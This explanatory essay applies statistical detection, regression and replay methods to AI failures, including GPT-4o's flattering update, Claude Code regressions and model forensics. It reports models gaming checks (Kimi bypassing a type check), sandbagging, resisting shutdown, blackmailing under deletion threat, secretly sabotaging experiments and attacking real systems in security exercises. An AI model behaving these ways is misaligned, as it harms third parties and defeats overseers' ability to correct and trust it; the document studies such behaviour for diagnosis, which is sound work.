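OpenAI had most of these tools when it released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company ran fixed tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and that the results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version while the others keep the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

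Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the update's good test results and decided to release it. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the old version.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. The A/B test counted how often users gave an answer a thumbs-up, but OpenAI had also added such ratings to the update's training as a reward. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that uses the same kind of rating. The testers' impressions were the only independent measurement OpenAI had, and it now says it should have paid closer attention to them.

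OpenAI could have tested the experts' unease by asking people to rate several hundred pairs of answers for flattery, without telling them which version wrote each answer. The unease of a few experts may not be enough to justify stopping a release, because experts who try every update will often find something odd.

### The infrastructure faults of August 2025

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults in the systems that serve its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the first fault worse, and two days later it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began.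 About 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems looked at first like normal variation. A fault that affects few requests can be hard to detect in the overall failure rate. Suppose 1% of requests fail on the right servers and 10% fail on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises from 1% to only 1.07%, and detecting the rise would take about 310,000 independent requests from each of the periods before and after the change. If 16% are misrouted, about 1,300 from each period would be enough. Comparing the affected servers directly with the others would take only about 100 requests from each group.

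Anthropic's tests were also poorly suited to the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss it. Tests on a separate server would not have revealed a routing fault. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

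Users noticed the problem before tests detected it, and Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), credits their detailed reports with helping to isolate the faults. But complaints are not always reliable either. In 2024, The Decoder reports, users complained that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse, although Anthropic said it had not changed the model or how it was served. In 2026 users' complaints were again justified, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced them to three separate changes.

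### Why incident counts are weak evidence

Public counts of AI incidents have the same weakness as complaint counts. The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails, how likely someone is to notice a failure, and how likely that person is to report it. If use grows by half and the share of failures that people report doubles, the count triples even though the systems are as reliable as before.

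The security incidents of 2026 show how one report can lead to others. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents it found. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the publicity about OpenAI, these incidents might never have been counted.

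Entry dates can also mislead. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, is dated 1 September, but the events took place between April and July. A chart based on entry dates would show a burst of incidents in late summer because that is when companies looked for them. Reporting rules also change. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers much less serious behaviour, such as submitting a form on a real website, as part of an effort to publish such reports more often. A count of Anthropic's reports will therefore rise in late 2026 whether or not its models have become more dangerous.

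Anthropic's July review is more informative because it gives the total number of test runs, 141,006. Four of the six runs that reached real systems attacked the same company in the same exercise, so it is safer to count three independent events. If the runs were comparable, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be about 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs. A second review of the same size would have to find 12 incidents to show at the 5% level that the rate had changed. Finding six, double the first count, would be very weak evidence of a change.

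BTW Media points out, however, that the runs differed in model, task, configuration and date, and argues that 141,006 is the scope of a review and should not be used as the basis of a general failure rate. Anthropic's later search of about 481 million transcripts supports this objection, because it found no case as serious beyond the four already known. The rate was one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the July review and one per 120 million in the wider search. It fell by a factor of more than 2,500 because Anthropic had added transcripts from many kinds of work in which such an incident was much less likely.

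A useful denominator would include only runs in which the model could have reached a real system, sorted by model and type of task. Even then, comparing three models in three different exercises isn't a controlled comparison, as Anthropic said in July. It later ran several models through a simulated version of one exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These figures are better evidence of whether the models differ than any count of real incidents could be, although Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to real systems.

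### When the baseline won't stay still

One objection is that these methods cannot work for long because the system changes before the bank has finished measuring its normal variation. Climate scientists have records going back more than a century, while the bank may replace its model twice a year and its customers may find new uses for it every month.

The objection is largely right for past traffic. A held-back group is the best answer to it, because both versions serve customers from the same pool on the same days. If a hard Monday raises failures equally in both groups, the difference between them stays the same. The bank should keep each customer in one group across all their conversations, since an assistant with memory may carry the effects of one conversation into the next.

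The comparison still needs a lot of data. If the bank keeps only 5% of its customers on the old version, it needs about 413,000 conversations in total to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, which would take 41 weeks. An equal split needs about 86,000, which would take just under nine weeks. A small company may have too few conversations for this and have to rely on fixed prompts, which it can run on both versions as often as it can afford. Operators shouldn't leave customers on an old version with a known security flaw, and some can't keep the old version at all because their provider has withdrawn it.

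A control group reveals only the effects of whatever differs between the groups. If the old and new versions run on the same faulty servers, both get worse and the comparison doesn't show the fault. The operator needs fixed prompts or a record of past performance to detect such a fault.

Slow decline is the hardest change to detect. Suppose ten updates in a row each raise the failure rate by 0.02 percentage points, taking it from 1.0% to 1.2%. Detecting any one of these increases would require almost four million conversations in each group, so an operator who compares each version only with the one before it could approve all ten. Keeping one old version running for a few years and testing every new version against it would make the accumulated change much easier to detect.

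## Attributing a change by its pattern across users and dates

After detecting a change, an operator can use its release log to find the pattern expected from each possible cause, much as climate scientists use a model of the atmosphere. Each pattern consists of the users, models, kinds of session and dates that a release, setting or fault reaches. A regression can then estimate how much each pattern contributes to the failures.

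Anthropic's account of the trouble with Claude Code, published on 23 April 2026 after weeks of complaints, is detailed enough to show how this could work. It lists three causes, with the dates and models for each. It doesn't mention using a regression and gives no failure rates, so the rates in the worked example below are invented.

### Three changes that looked like one decline

All three causes were in the harness. The first was a deliberate change to a setting. Claude models reason in writing before they act, and on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, called effort, from high to medium because long reasoning had made the program look frozen. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

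The second was a fault introduced on 26 March, when Anthropic tried to speed up sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. The program was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

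The third was an instruction, in force from 16 to 20 April, that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers.

A programmer who had chosen high effort and worked in short sessions might have noticed nothing before 16 April. One who left sessions open overnight might have had the most trouble in late March. Their reports would have differed in both date and symptoms. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". It began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the reports from normal variation in feedback.

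Anthropic's tests missed the problems for several reasons. They had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less capable, and Anthropic accepted this in exchange for speed. The length limit passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

The idle-session fault got past code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it. A test that starts a fresh session and finishes within an hour can't trigger the fault. Staff often used a different version of the program than customers did. Even when they tested the public version, a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the fault in most command-line sessions.

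### Which sessions isolate which cause

The table uses Anthropic's dates and covers users who kept the default effort. The "older models" are Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

| Dates | Older models, session never idle for an hour | Older models, session once idle for over an hour | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | None | None | Not released |
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | Lower effort | Not released |
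| 26 March–7 April | Lower effort | Lower effort, lost reasoning | Not released |
| 8–10 April | None | Lost reasoning | Not released |
| 11–15 April | None | None | Not released |
| 16–20 April | Length limit | Length limit | Length limit, new model, new effort level |

An investigator can isolate the effect of the lower effort by comparing sessions from 4 to 25 March with earlier ones. Idle sessions from 8 to 10 April can be used to isolate the effect of the lost reasoning, though they cover only three days. For the length limit from 16 April, the investigator can use the older models but not Opus 4.7, which according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) arrived on the same day with a new effort level.

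Two causes were active between 26 March and 7 April, and the overall failure rate for those dates doesn't show how much each contributed. Comparing it with the rate for the weeks before is unreliable because something else changed on 26 March. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic also announced that day that Free, Pro and Max subscribers would use up their session limits faster at busy hours, which may have changed when and how they worked. An investigator can avoid this problem by splitting the sessions by idle time. Idle and fresh sessions had the same limits and the same default effort, so if the gap between their failure rates widened after 26 March, the likely cause is the lost reasoning.

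Some customers work mostly in idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison, who had 11 such sessions open when the postmortem appeared, estimates that he spends more time in them than in recently started ones.

Real release records are more complicated than the table. The release that fixed the lost reasoning on 10 April also fixed a fault that made large sessions lose part of the conversation when users closed and resumed them. That fault would also make a model seem forgetful. An investigator could separate the two by looking at sessions that users had left open and never closed.

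The end date of 7 April for the lower effort is also wrong for many users. VentureBeat reports that the 7 April change covered Team and Enterprise customers and those who paid through an API key or a cloud provider. Pro and Max subscribers got high effort back on the older models only with a release on 22 April, described in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. An investigator who used 7 April for everyone would see no improvement among these subscribers and might conclude that effort had made no difference.

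This delay is useful if the right dates are compared. Team and Max subscribers had both moved to medium effort on 4 March, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*. From 11 to 15 April, their default effort differed while neither of the other two causes was active. If Team customers improved after 7 April and Max subscribers didn't, that would be good evidence that the lower effort had done harm. Comparing each group with its own past also accounts for differences in the work they do.

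### A regression with invented failure rates

The investigator first needs something to count. Scientific American reports that Claude Code already scans what users type for signs of frustration, to see whether the rate goes up or down from one release to the next. The example below uses the share of sessions that fail:

failure rate = a + sI + eE + lL + vV + ε

Here a is the normal failure rate in fresh sessions. Each capital letter is 1 where its condition applies and 0 elsewhere. I stands for idle sessions, E for lower effort, L for lost reasoning and V for the length limit. The lowercase letters before them are the effects to estimate, in percentage points. Idle sessions need their own term, s, because they may fail more often even without a fault, for instance if they contain longer tasks. ε is random variation.

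These invented rates are for users of the older models who kept the default effort. The last column assumes that a fifth of sessions have been idle.

| Dates | Fresh sessions | Idle sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | 10% | 12% | 10.4% |
| 4–25 March | 12% | 14% | 12.4% |
| 26 March–7 April | 12% | 23% | 14.2% |
| 8–10 April | 10% | 18% | 11.6% |
| 11–15 April | 10% | 12% | 10.4% |
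| 16–20 April | 11% | 13% | 11.4% |

Ordinary least squares on the 12 rates for fresh and idle sessions gives 2.6 points for lower effort, 7.4 for lost reasoning and 1.2 for the length limit. But the fit is poor, because the fitted rate for idle sessions is 1.2 points too low for 26 March–7 April and 1.2 points too high for 8–10 April. If each rate has a standard error of 0.4 points, the residual test from climate science gives about 22. The fit then fails at the 5% level, where the threshold is 14 for seven degrees of freedom (12 rates minus five estimates).

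The fit fails because the regression only adds the separate effects of each cause. The invented rates include 3 extra points in sessions with both lower effort and lost reasoning, since a model that reasons less is also less likely to work out again what it has lost. Adding an interaction term, mEL, which applies only where both causes are present, makes the regression fit exactly. The estimated effects are then 2 points for lower effort, 6 for lost reasoning, 1 for the length limit and 3 for the combination.

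The combination also makes it impossible to divide the blame between the two causes. From 26 March to 7 April, the overall failure rate is 3.8 points above normal. Restoring high effort would have removed 2.6 of those points and fixing the fault would have removed 1.8, a total of 4.4. As with EchoLeak, the shares add up to more than 100% because removing either cause also removes the extra harm from the combination.

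Anthropic's account contains two real interactions. The length limit hurt code quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have done less harm with the earlier instructions. The change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the idle-session fault, so the fault reached fewer sessions than the table suggests. If it reached only a quarter of idle sessions, an average effect of 6 points across all of them would mean 24 points in the affected sessions and none in the rest.

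A climate model predicts how large an effect should be, but a release log does not, so an investigator can check only whether the effect differs from zero. Tests run before a release could provide a rough prediction of the effect's size, as Anthropic's tests of medium effort might have done.

### Users who chose their own effort

Claude Code users can set the effort level themselves, and the program saves their choice. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, telling users this on 6 March. The first cause, the change in the default, should therefore not have affected users who had already chosen high effort, but the other two could have. If these users' failure rate also rose on 4 March, something other than the default caused the rise.

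These users selected themselves, however, and probably have harder tasks. They might fail in 15% of sessions at high effort while default users fail in 12% at medium. A direct comparison would suggest that more reasoning makes the model worse. Comparing each group with its own past avoids this mistake. If the self-selected users' failure rate stays at 15% after 4 March while the default users' rate rises from 10% to 12%, the lower default is the likely cause.

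Users who switched to high effort after 4 March are a worse comparison group, because many switched after a bad week, and results often improve after a bad week anyway. An investigator should include only users who chose their setting before the change.

Cherny used the same logic in early April, when a user sent him five transcripts of poor results. He reported on the forum Hacker News, as bcherny, that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the default effort level as the cause. He also reported that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model determine how long to reason on each turn, and suggested switching it off. After switching it off, one user in the discussion reported a huge improvement, and another still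 got poor results. The postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among its three causes.

### The analysis from AMD

The most detailed outside analysis appeared three weeks before Anthropic's. According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, filed it as a complaint on GitHub on 2 April. It covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from a user's logs, gives the same figures.

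The best evidence in it is about the model's behavior. The model read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same time, the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the reported symptoms as closely matching the three causes, though the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim.

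The analysis linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. The change hid 1.5% of the reasoning on 5 March, more than half on 8 March and all of it by 12 March. Someone else independently reported a decline on 8 March, which seemed to confirm the link. But Cherny replied that the change affected only the display. He said two other changes could have reduced the reasoning itself, namely the lower effort and adaptive thinking, which had been the default since 9 February.

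The analysis was probably right that the model reasoned less, but it was wrong about which release was responsible. For a customer who kept every default setting, hiding the reasoning and lowering the effort had almost the same pattern because they began a day apart. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that hiding the reasoning did no harm. Users could change both settings, so the engineer could have tested this by running the same tasks with all four combinations of high or medium effort and visible or hidden reasoning.

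None of Anthropic's three causes explains the earlier part of the decline. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the first full week of February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of them began. Adaptive thinking is a plausible explanation. The user also ran more sessions at a time, five to ten or more in early March compared with one to three in February. This increase came too late to explain the February drop but could have contributed to the further fall in March.

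The baseline is also weak. Claude had deleted the January logs that held most of the earlier work. By the figures in the text, the good period contains only about 1,160 edits, against about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. In the week of 26 January the model read 21.8 files per edit, so the measure fell by more than two thirds within the period that the analysis treats as good. The decline was probably real, but a measure that varies this much is a poor guide to how large it was.

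Another figure in the analysis is even weaker evidence. The user had written a program to catch phrases such as "good stopping point", which the model used when it tried to end its work early. The program caught 173 of them in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. But the user had added each phrase after an incident, so the list was bound to fit the period it came from. It would have been fairer to fix the list on one day and count matches in the weeks that followed.

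### Causes that nobody listed

The regression can attribute a change only to the causes included in it, and the Claude Code case has many other possible causes. Anthropic published ten releases between 10 and 18 April alone, several with dozens of changes. VentureBeat reports that on 6 March Anthropic had also changed how long the program keeps earlier text ready for reuse. According to InfoQ, users complained that Claude Code was passing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. One user also reported that the length limit was still in the instructions after Anthropic said it had removed it. If so, the regression has the wrong end date for that cause.

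If an unlisted cause has its own pattern across users and dates, it leaves a misfit that the residual test may detect. If its pattern resembles that of a listed cause, the regression attributes its effect to the listed cause, as happened with the overlooked ozone loss. An investigator could make this mistake with the two faults that ended on 10 April.

Customers whose own software calls the models directly, without Claude Code, provide a further check, because Anthropic says none of the three causes affected them. If their failure rate had also risen in March, the investigator would have had to look for another cause in the model or the servers. VentureBeat reports that one public test that seemed to show a decline in the model itself had compared results from different sets of tasks. On 12 April the testing group BridgeMind announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to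 68.3%, but the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks they shared, accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was running short of computing power and rationing it. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denies degrading its models on purpose. Rationing would probably leave a pattern too, with less reasoning at busy hours. The text that benvanik posted tested this, with the prediction that American working hours would be the worst. After 8 March, the median was about 589 characters of reasoning in working hours and 485 in the evening and at night, the opposite of the prediction. The text then pointed to low values at 5 pm and 7 pm and still treated the greater variation between hours as evidence of rationing. One of the 24 hours is always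 the lowest, so choosing it afterwards is weak evidence.

### Releasing changes so that their patterns differ

Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts, a waiting period and broader tests for changes that might make the model less capable. Gradual rollouts limit the harm from a bad change. They also help with diagnosis if the company chooses the first users at random for each change and records who they are. If the same 5% of customers receive every change first, all the changes have nearly the same pattern across users.

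The bank that changed its assistant's model, instructions and search tool in one month could have avoided most of its difficulty by giving the new instructions to a random half of its customers and, in a separate draw, the new search tool to a random half. This would have created four groups of about equal size. Suppose 10% of conversations fail with neither change, 12% with only the new instructions, 16% with only the new tool and 21% with both. The instructions alone add 2 percentage points and the tool alone adds 6, but together they add 11, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects.

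With 10,000 independent conversations a week, the bank could estimate each change's average effect with a standard error of about 0.7 points after one week. The standard error for the interaction would be twice as large, so the bank would need about two weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting those 3 points. Ten changes form 45 possible pairs, and the bank would have to decide in advance which ones to examine. It would also have to run several versions at once, and it shouldn't delay an urgent security fix to get a clean comparison.

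A company can also record the expected pattern of each change before release. The record would state which users, models and sessions the change should reach, which version of the program it starts with, and its expected effect. Without such a record, an investigator who compares 20 groups of users over five periods can expect about five false alarms at the 5% level.

Registration can also expose a change that affects more than it was meant to. Anthropic added the length limit while preparing for Opus 4.7, but the limit also affected the two older models, and the company has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the intended model. Nobody could have registered the idle-session fault in advance, since it was unknown, but Anthropic could have recorded on 26 March that the change was meant only for sessions idle for more than an hour. Investigators would then have known to check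 those sessions first.

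## Rerunning the system without the suspected cause

An engineer who has saved the state of an AI system can rerun it without a suspected cause and measure how likely the incident would have been. Climate scientists have to estimate such odds from models. Rerunning the system works even for a single incident that affected one user, where there are no groups or dates to compare.

### How a replay works

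The engineer first restores the system as it was shortly before the failure, with the same model, instructions, conversation and files. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who investigate why models misbehave, lists the full message history and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum needed. The engineer then runs the unchanged system many times to see how often the failure recurs, and repeats the same number of runs with one thing changed. The difference between the two failure rates is the estimated effect of the change.

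The unchanged runs are needed because the original run may have been a fluke, as it probably was for the research model that called off its attack on a real company. When Anthropic restarted that run from the point where it had stopped, the model called off the attack within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's in a security exercise. The model might not have recognized that the company was real, or might have assumed it had permission. Anthropic restarted the run near the attack and added different pieces of evidence to the transcript.

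| Addition to the transcript | Any action against the company | Attempts to change data, bypass logins or scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model had already called the website real in its reasoning. Signs that the model lacked permission had a large effect. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version. If that is the correct number, the 95% interval for the banner's effect is a drop of about 28 to 64 percentage points. Even if the model took no actions in 48 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

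Detecting an effect this large takes few runs. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, about 15 runs of each version would usually be enough to tell 69% from 23%. Detecting that a change had halved the failure rate would take about 320 runs of each version if the original rate was 13%, and about 47,000 if it was one in 1,000.

The engineer also has to choose where in the transcript to restart. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, during a run of 1,881 actions. If the behaviour has a single turning point, an engineer can find it by repeatedly halving the stretch of transcript that contains it. For a run of this length, that would take about 11 restart points, with many reruns from each.

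Restarting the system just before the harmful act holds its history fixed, like the storyline approach to extreme weather, while restarting from the beginning lets everything vary, as in a risk-based study. The two methods can give different answers because a model tends to continue what it is already doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope into runs of Mythos 5. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

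### The arithmetic of one experiment

Hopman and colleagues studied a test scenario in which AI models blackmail people after learning that they face deletion. The instructions included a sentence telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with this sentence and 18% without it. The formulas for extreme weather then give:

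probability ratio = 0.86/0.18 ≈ 4.8

probability of necessity = 1 − 0.18/0.86 ≈ 0.79

probability of sufficiency = (0.86 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.83

If the model blackmails someone with the sentence present, there is a 79% chance that it would not have done so without it. If the model behaves well without the sentence, there is an 83% chance that adding it would have led to blackmail. Unlike human emissions in the 2003 heatwave, the sentence is fairly close to being both necessary and sufficient.

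These figures assume that the two sets of runs differed only in the sentence, and that the sentence never prevents blackmail that would otherwise have occurred. Nobody can check the second assumption, because no run can happen both with and without the sentence, but dropping it changes the figures little. The probability of necessity could then be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.95, and the probability of sufficiency from 0.83 to 1. Chance adds further uncertainty. With 100 runs of each version, for example, the 95% interval would be about 3.1 to 7.3 for the probability ratio and 0.68 to 0.86 for the probability of necessity.

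The results describe Claude's behaviour in this scenario and not in general use, where few users threaten to delete a model and also give it the means to blackmail them. Shares can overlap, as with EchoLeak, so a necessity of 0.79 for one cause does not limit all the others to a total of 0.21. The threat of deletion, for example, may be necessary for nearly every case of blackmail.

The experiment also doesn't show why the sentence has this effect. The essay cites evidence against the most obvious explanation, self-preservation. In a study by Macar and colleagues, sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

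### Mistake or misalignment

The right remedy for a harmful act depends on the reason for it. Suppose a coding agent deletes the program that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them may be enough. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it will probably look for a way around the filter.

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a harmful act as misalignment if the AI system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm.

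*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a two-step method for telling them apart. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning to collect possible explanations. They then change the instructions or surroundings to test what each explanation predicts. The researchers practised on six environments in which models misbehave. They could not independently check a model's motives, so they relied on agreement between different experiments.

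One of their cases involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Its task was to add an automatic check for type errors, a common kind of programming mistake, to a software library and then commit (save) a small file. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi was supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check. It often mentioned in its reasoning how much work the fixes would be.

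| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it uses the workaround less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| Kimi mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors alone | When the question is put in the third person, it sometimes advises against fixing them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the developer would object | After a workaround, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss what it did | It did not |

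The first result alone has another possible explanation, because a model might also consider it improper to rewrite large amounts of someone else's code. The second result is evidence against that explanation, and together the two results are fairly good evidence that Kimi was avoiding work.

The third result is much weaker. Kimi may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice of reviews. It may also have tended to take shortcuts but not to hide them, and the definition of misalignment doesn't require hiding. Kimi's reasoning sometimes described its own approach as more proper than the user's, which suggests that it distinguished between the two. The researchers conclude that Kimi really did avoid effort and that they found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they say they could easily be wrong.

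They advise giving little weight to a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked. Researchers could check this by training a model to cover its tracks and giving it the same choice of reviews. If that model didn't choose the narrow review either, Kimi's result would mean very little.

### When a clearer instruction proves too little

Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the models had also been told to finish the problems. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared, and they concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction to follow.

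Critics of such experiments object that some edit will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, and that an investigator can then describe the edit as removing confusion. The sentence about priority resolves an ambiguity, but it is also a firmer order, which a model that resisted shutdown to protect itself might obey too. Suppose the edit would stop the resistance 95% of the time if the model was confused and 60% of the time if it was protecting itself. A successful edit would then raise the odds of confusion over self-protection by a factor of only about 1.6.

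A better test would make a change for which the two explanations predict different results. For instance, researchers could tell the model that it will be restarted an hour after the shutdown. This should have little effect on a model that is confused about its instructions, but it might have a large effect on one that is trying to survive.

Investigators can mistake misalignment for confusion. The Kimi researchers found that another model, DeepSeek R1, often did badly on a mathematics test because it took a document about the consequences of high scores as an instruction to underperform. Edits that removed this confusion also worked on OpenAI's o3, which suggested that o3 was confused too. But another team, using a larger set of ablations, had found that o3 was at least partly trying to avoid consequences for its deployment. The Kimi researchers later acknowledged that they had not investigated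 o3 rigorously and that their results could mislead.

Anthropic had to revise a similar conclusion about Mythos 5. In July it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. If that belief was the cause, evidence that the internet was real should have made attacks less common. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI upload, such evidence raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. A line explicitly stating that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, though in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

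The model didn't make a simple mistake in this case, because it explained away the evidence, but it may not have knowingly defied anyone either. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and counts it as misalignment, although it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

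### Searching for combinations of causes

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that back each other up, as in the simulated car crash where removing a single obstacle made no difference. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal theory of actual causation for such cases. It represents a situation as variables and equations that describe how the variables depend on one another. The investigator changes one or more variables, holds others at their actual values if necessary, and works out whether the outcome would still occur.

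Yaacov and colleagues use this theory to search for the causes of a crash. To find a necessary set, they start with all the obstacles on the track and look for a group whose removal prevents the crash. To find a sufficient set, they start with an empty track and look for a group that reproduces the crash when added. Each group must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of it would have the same effect.

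With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible groups, so their search for necessary sets takes a shortcut:

1. Remove 50 random groups of obstacles, one group at a time, and run the simulation after each removal.
2. Keep the groups that changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller successful group.
3. Score each obstacle as one divided by the size of the smallest remaining group it belongs to.
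4. Remove obstacles from the full track in order of score until the crash no longer happens.
5. Put back any obstacle whose removal turns out to be unnecessary.

On one type of track with 19 obstacles, this took 161 simulations, compared with 402 for a search that tried every group in order of size. Across all the tracks, the reduction ranged from about 5% to 78%.

An engineer could do the same with the instructions, documents and tool results in an AI agent's transcript. But a language model, unlike the car simulation, may give a different result each time it is run. If each group needed 20 runs, those 161 simulations would become more than 3,000. The engineer would also have to decide how large a drop in the failure rate counts as preventing the failure.

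*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses a version of the theory that allows for chance. An event is a cause if the failure is more probable with it than without it, while other relevant conditions stay the same. In the paper's example, a car has to climb out of a valley, and because of noise its first move is equally likely to end in either of two positions. The car passes through the first position and then fails with probability 0.345, and does so through the second with probability 0.15. It therefore fails 69% of the time from the first position and 30% of the time from the second, so reaching the first position counts as a cause of failure.

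Their method needs a complete list of the system's possible states and the probability of moving between them. Nobody has such a list for an agent that writes free text and browses the internet. Engineers can use the definition to decide which probabilities to compare, but they have to estimate those probabilities from replays.

### When a replay differs from the original

Some failures are too rare to reproduce. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, an engineer needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite earlier work that identifies the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Restarting the run closer to the failure makes the failure more likely to recur, but the engineer then can't test causes that acted before the restart point.

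The outside world may also have changed. An assistant that searched the web last month will get different results today. Saved results help only if the model makes the same searches, and a useful edit will often lead it to make different ones. In Anthropic's incidents, a faithful rerun would have meant attacking real companies again. Anthropic instead had a Claude model invent the replies from outside systems, and it warns that the models may behave differently in such replays than they did originally.

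Operators may no longer have the original model, as with the research model that OpenAI locked away after the Hugging Face intrusion. A newer model is a poor substitute. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5's transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and let several models take the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in about 85%. An investigator with only the successor would have greatly underestimated the likelihood of the failure.

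A model may also detect that it is in a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent objects to a planned experiment at an AI company. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It wrote that the situation might be a test in 12 of the 20 runs, and it secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test affected how often the model did this, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

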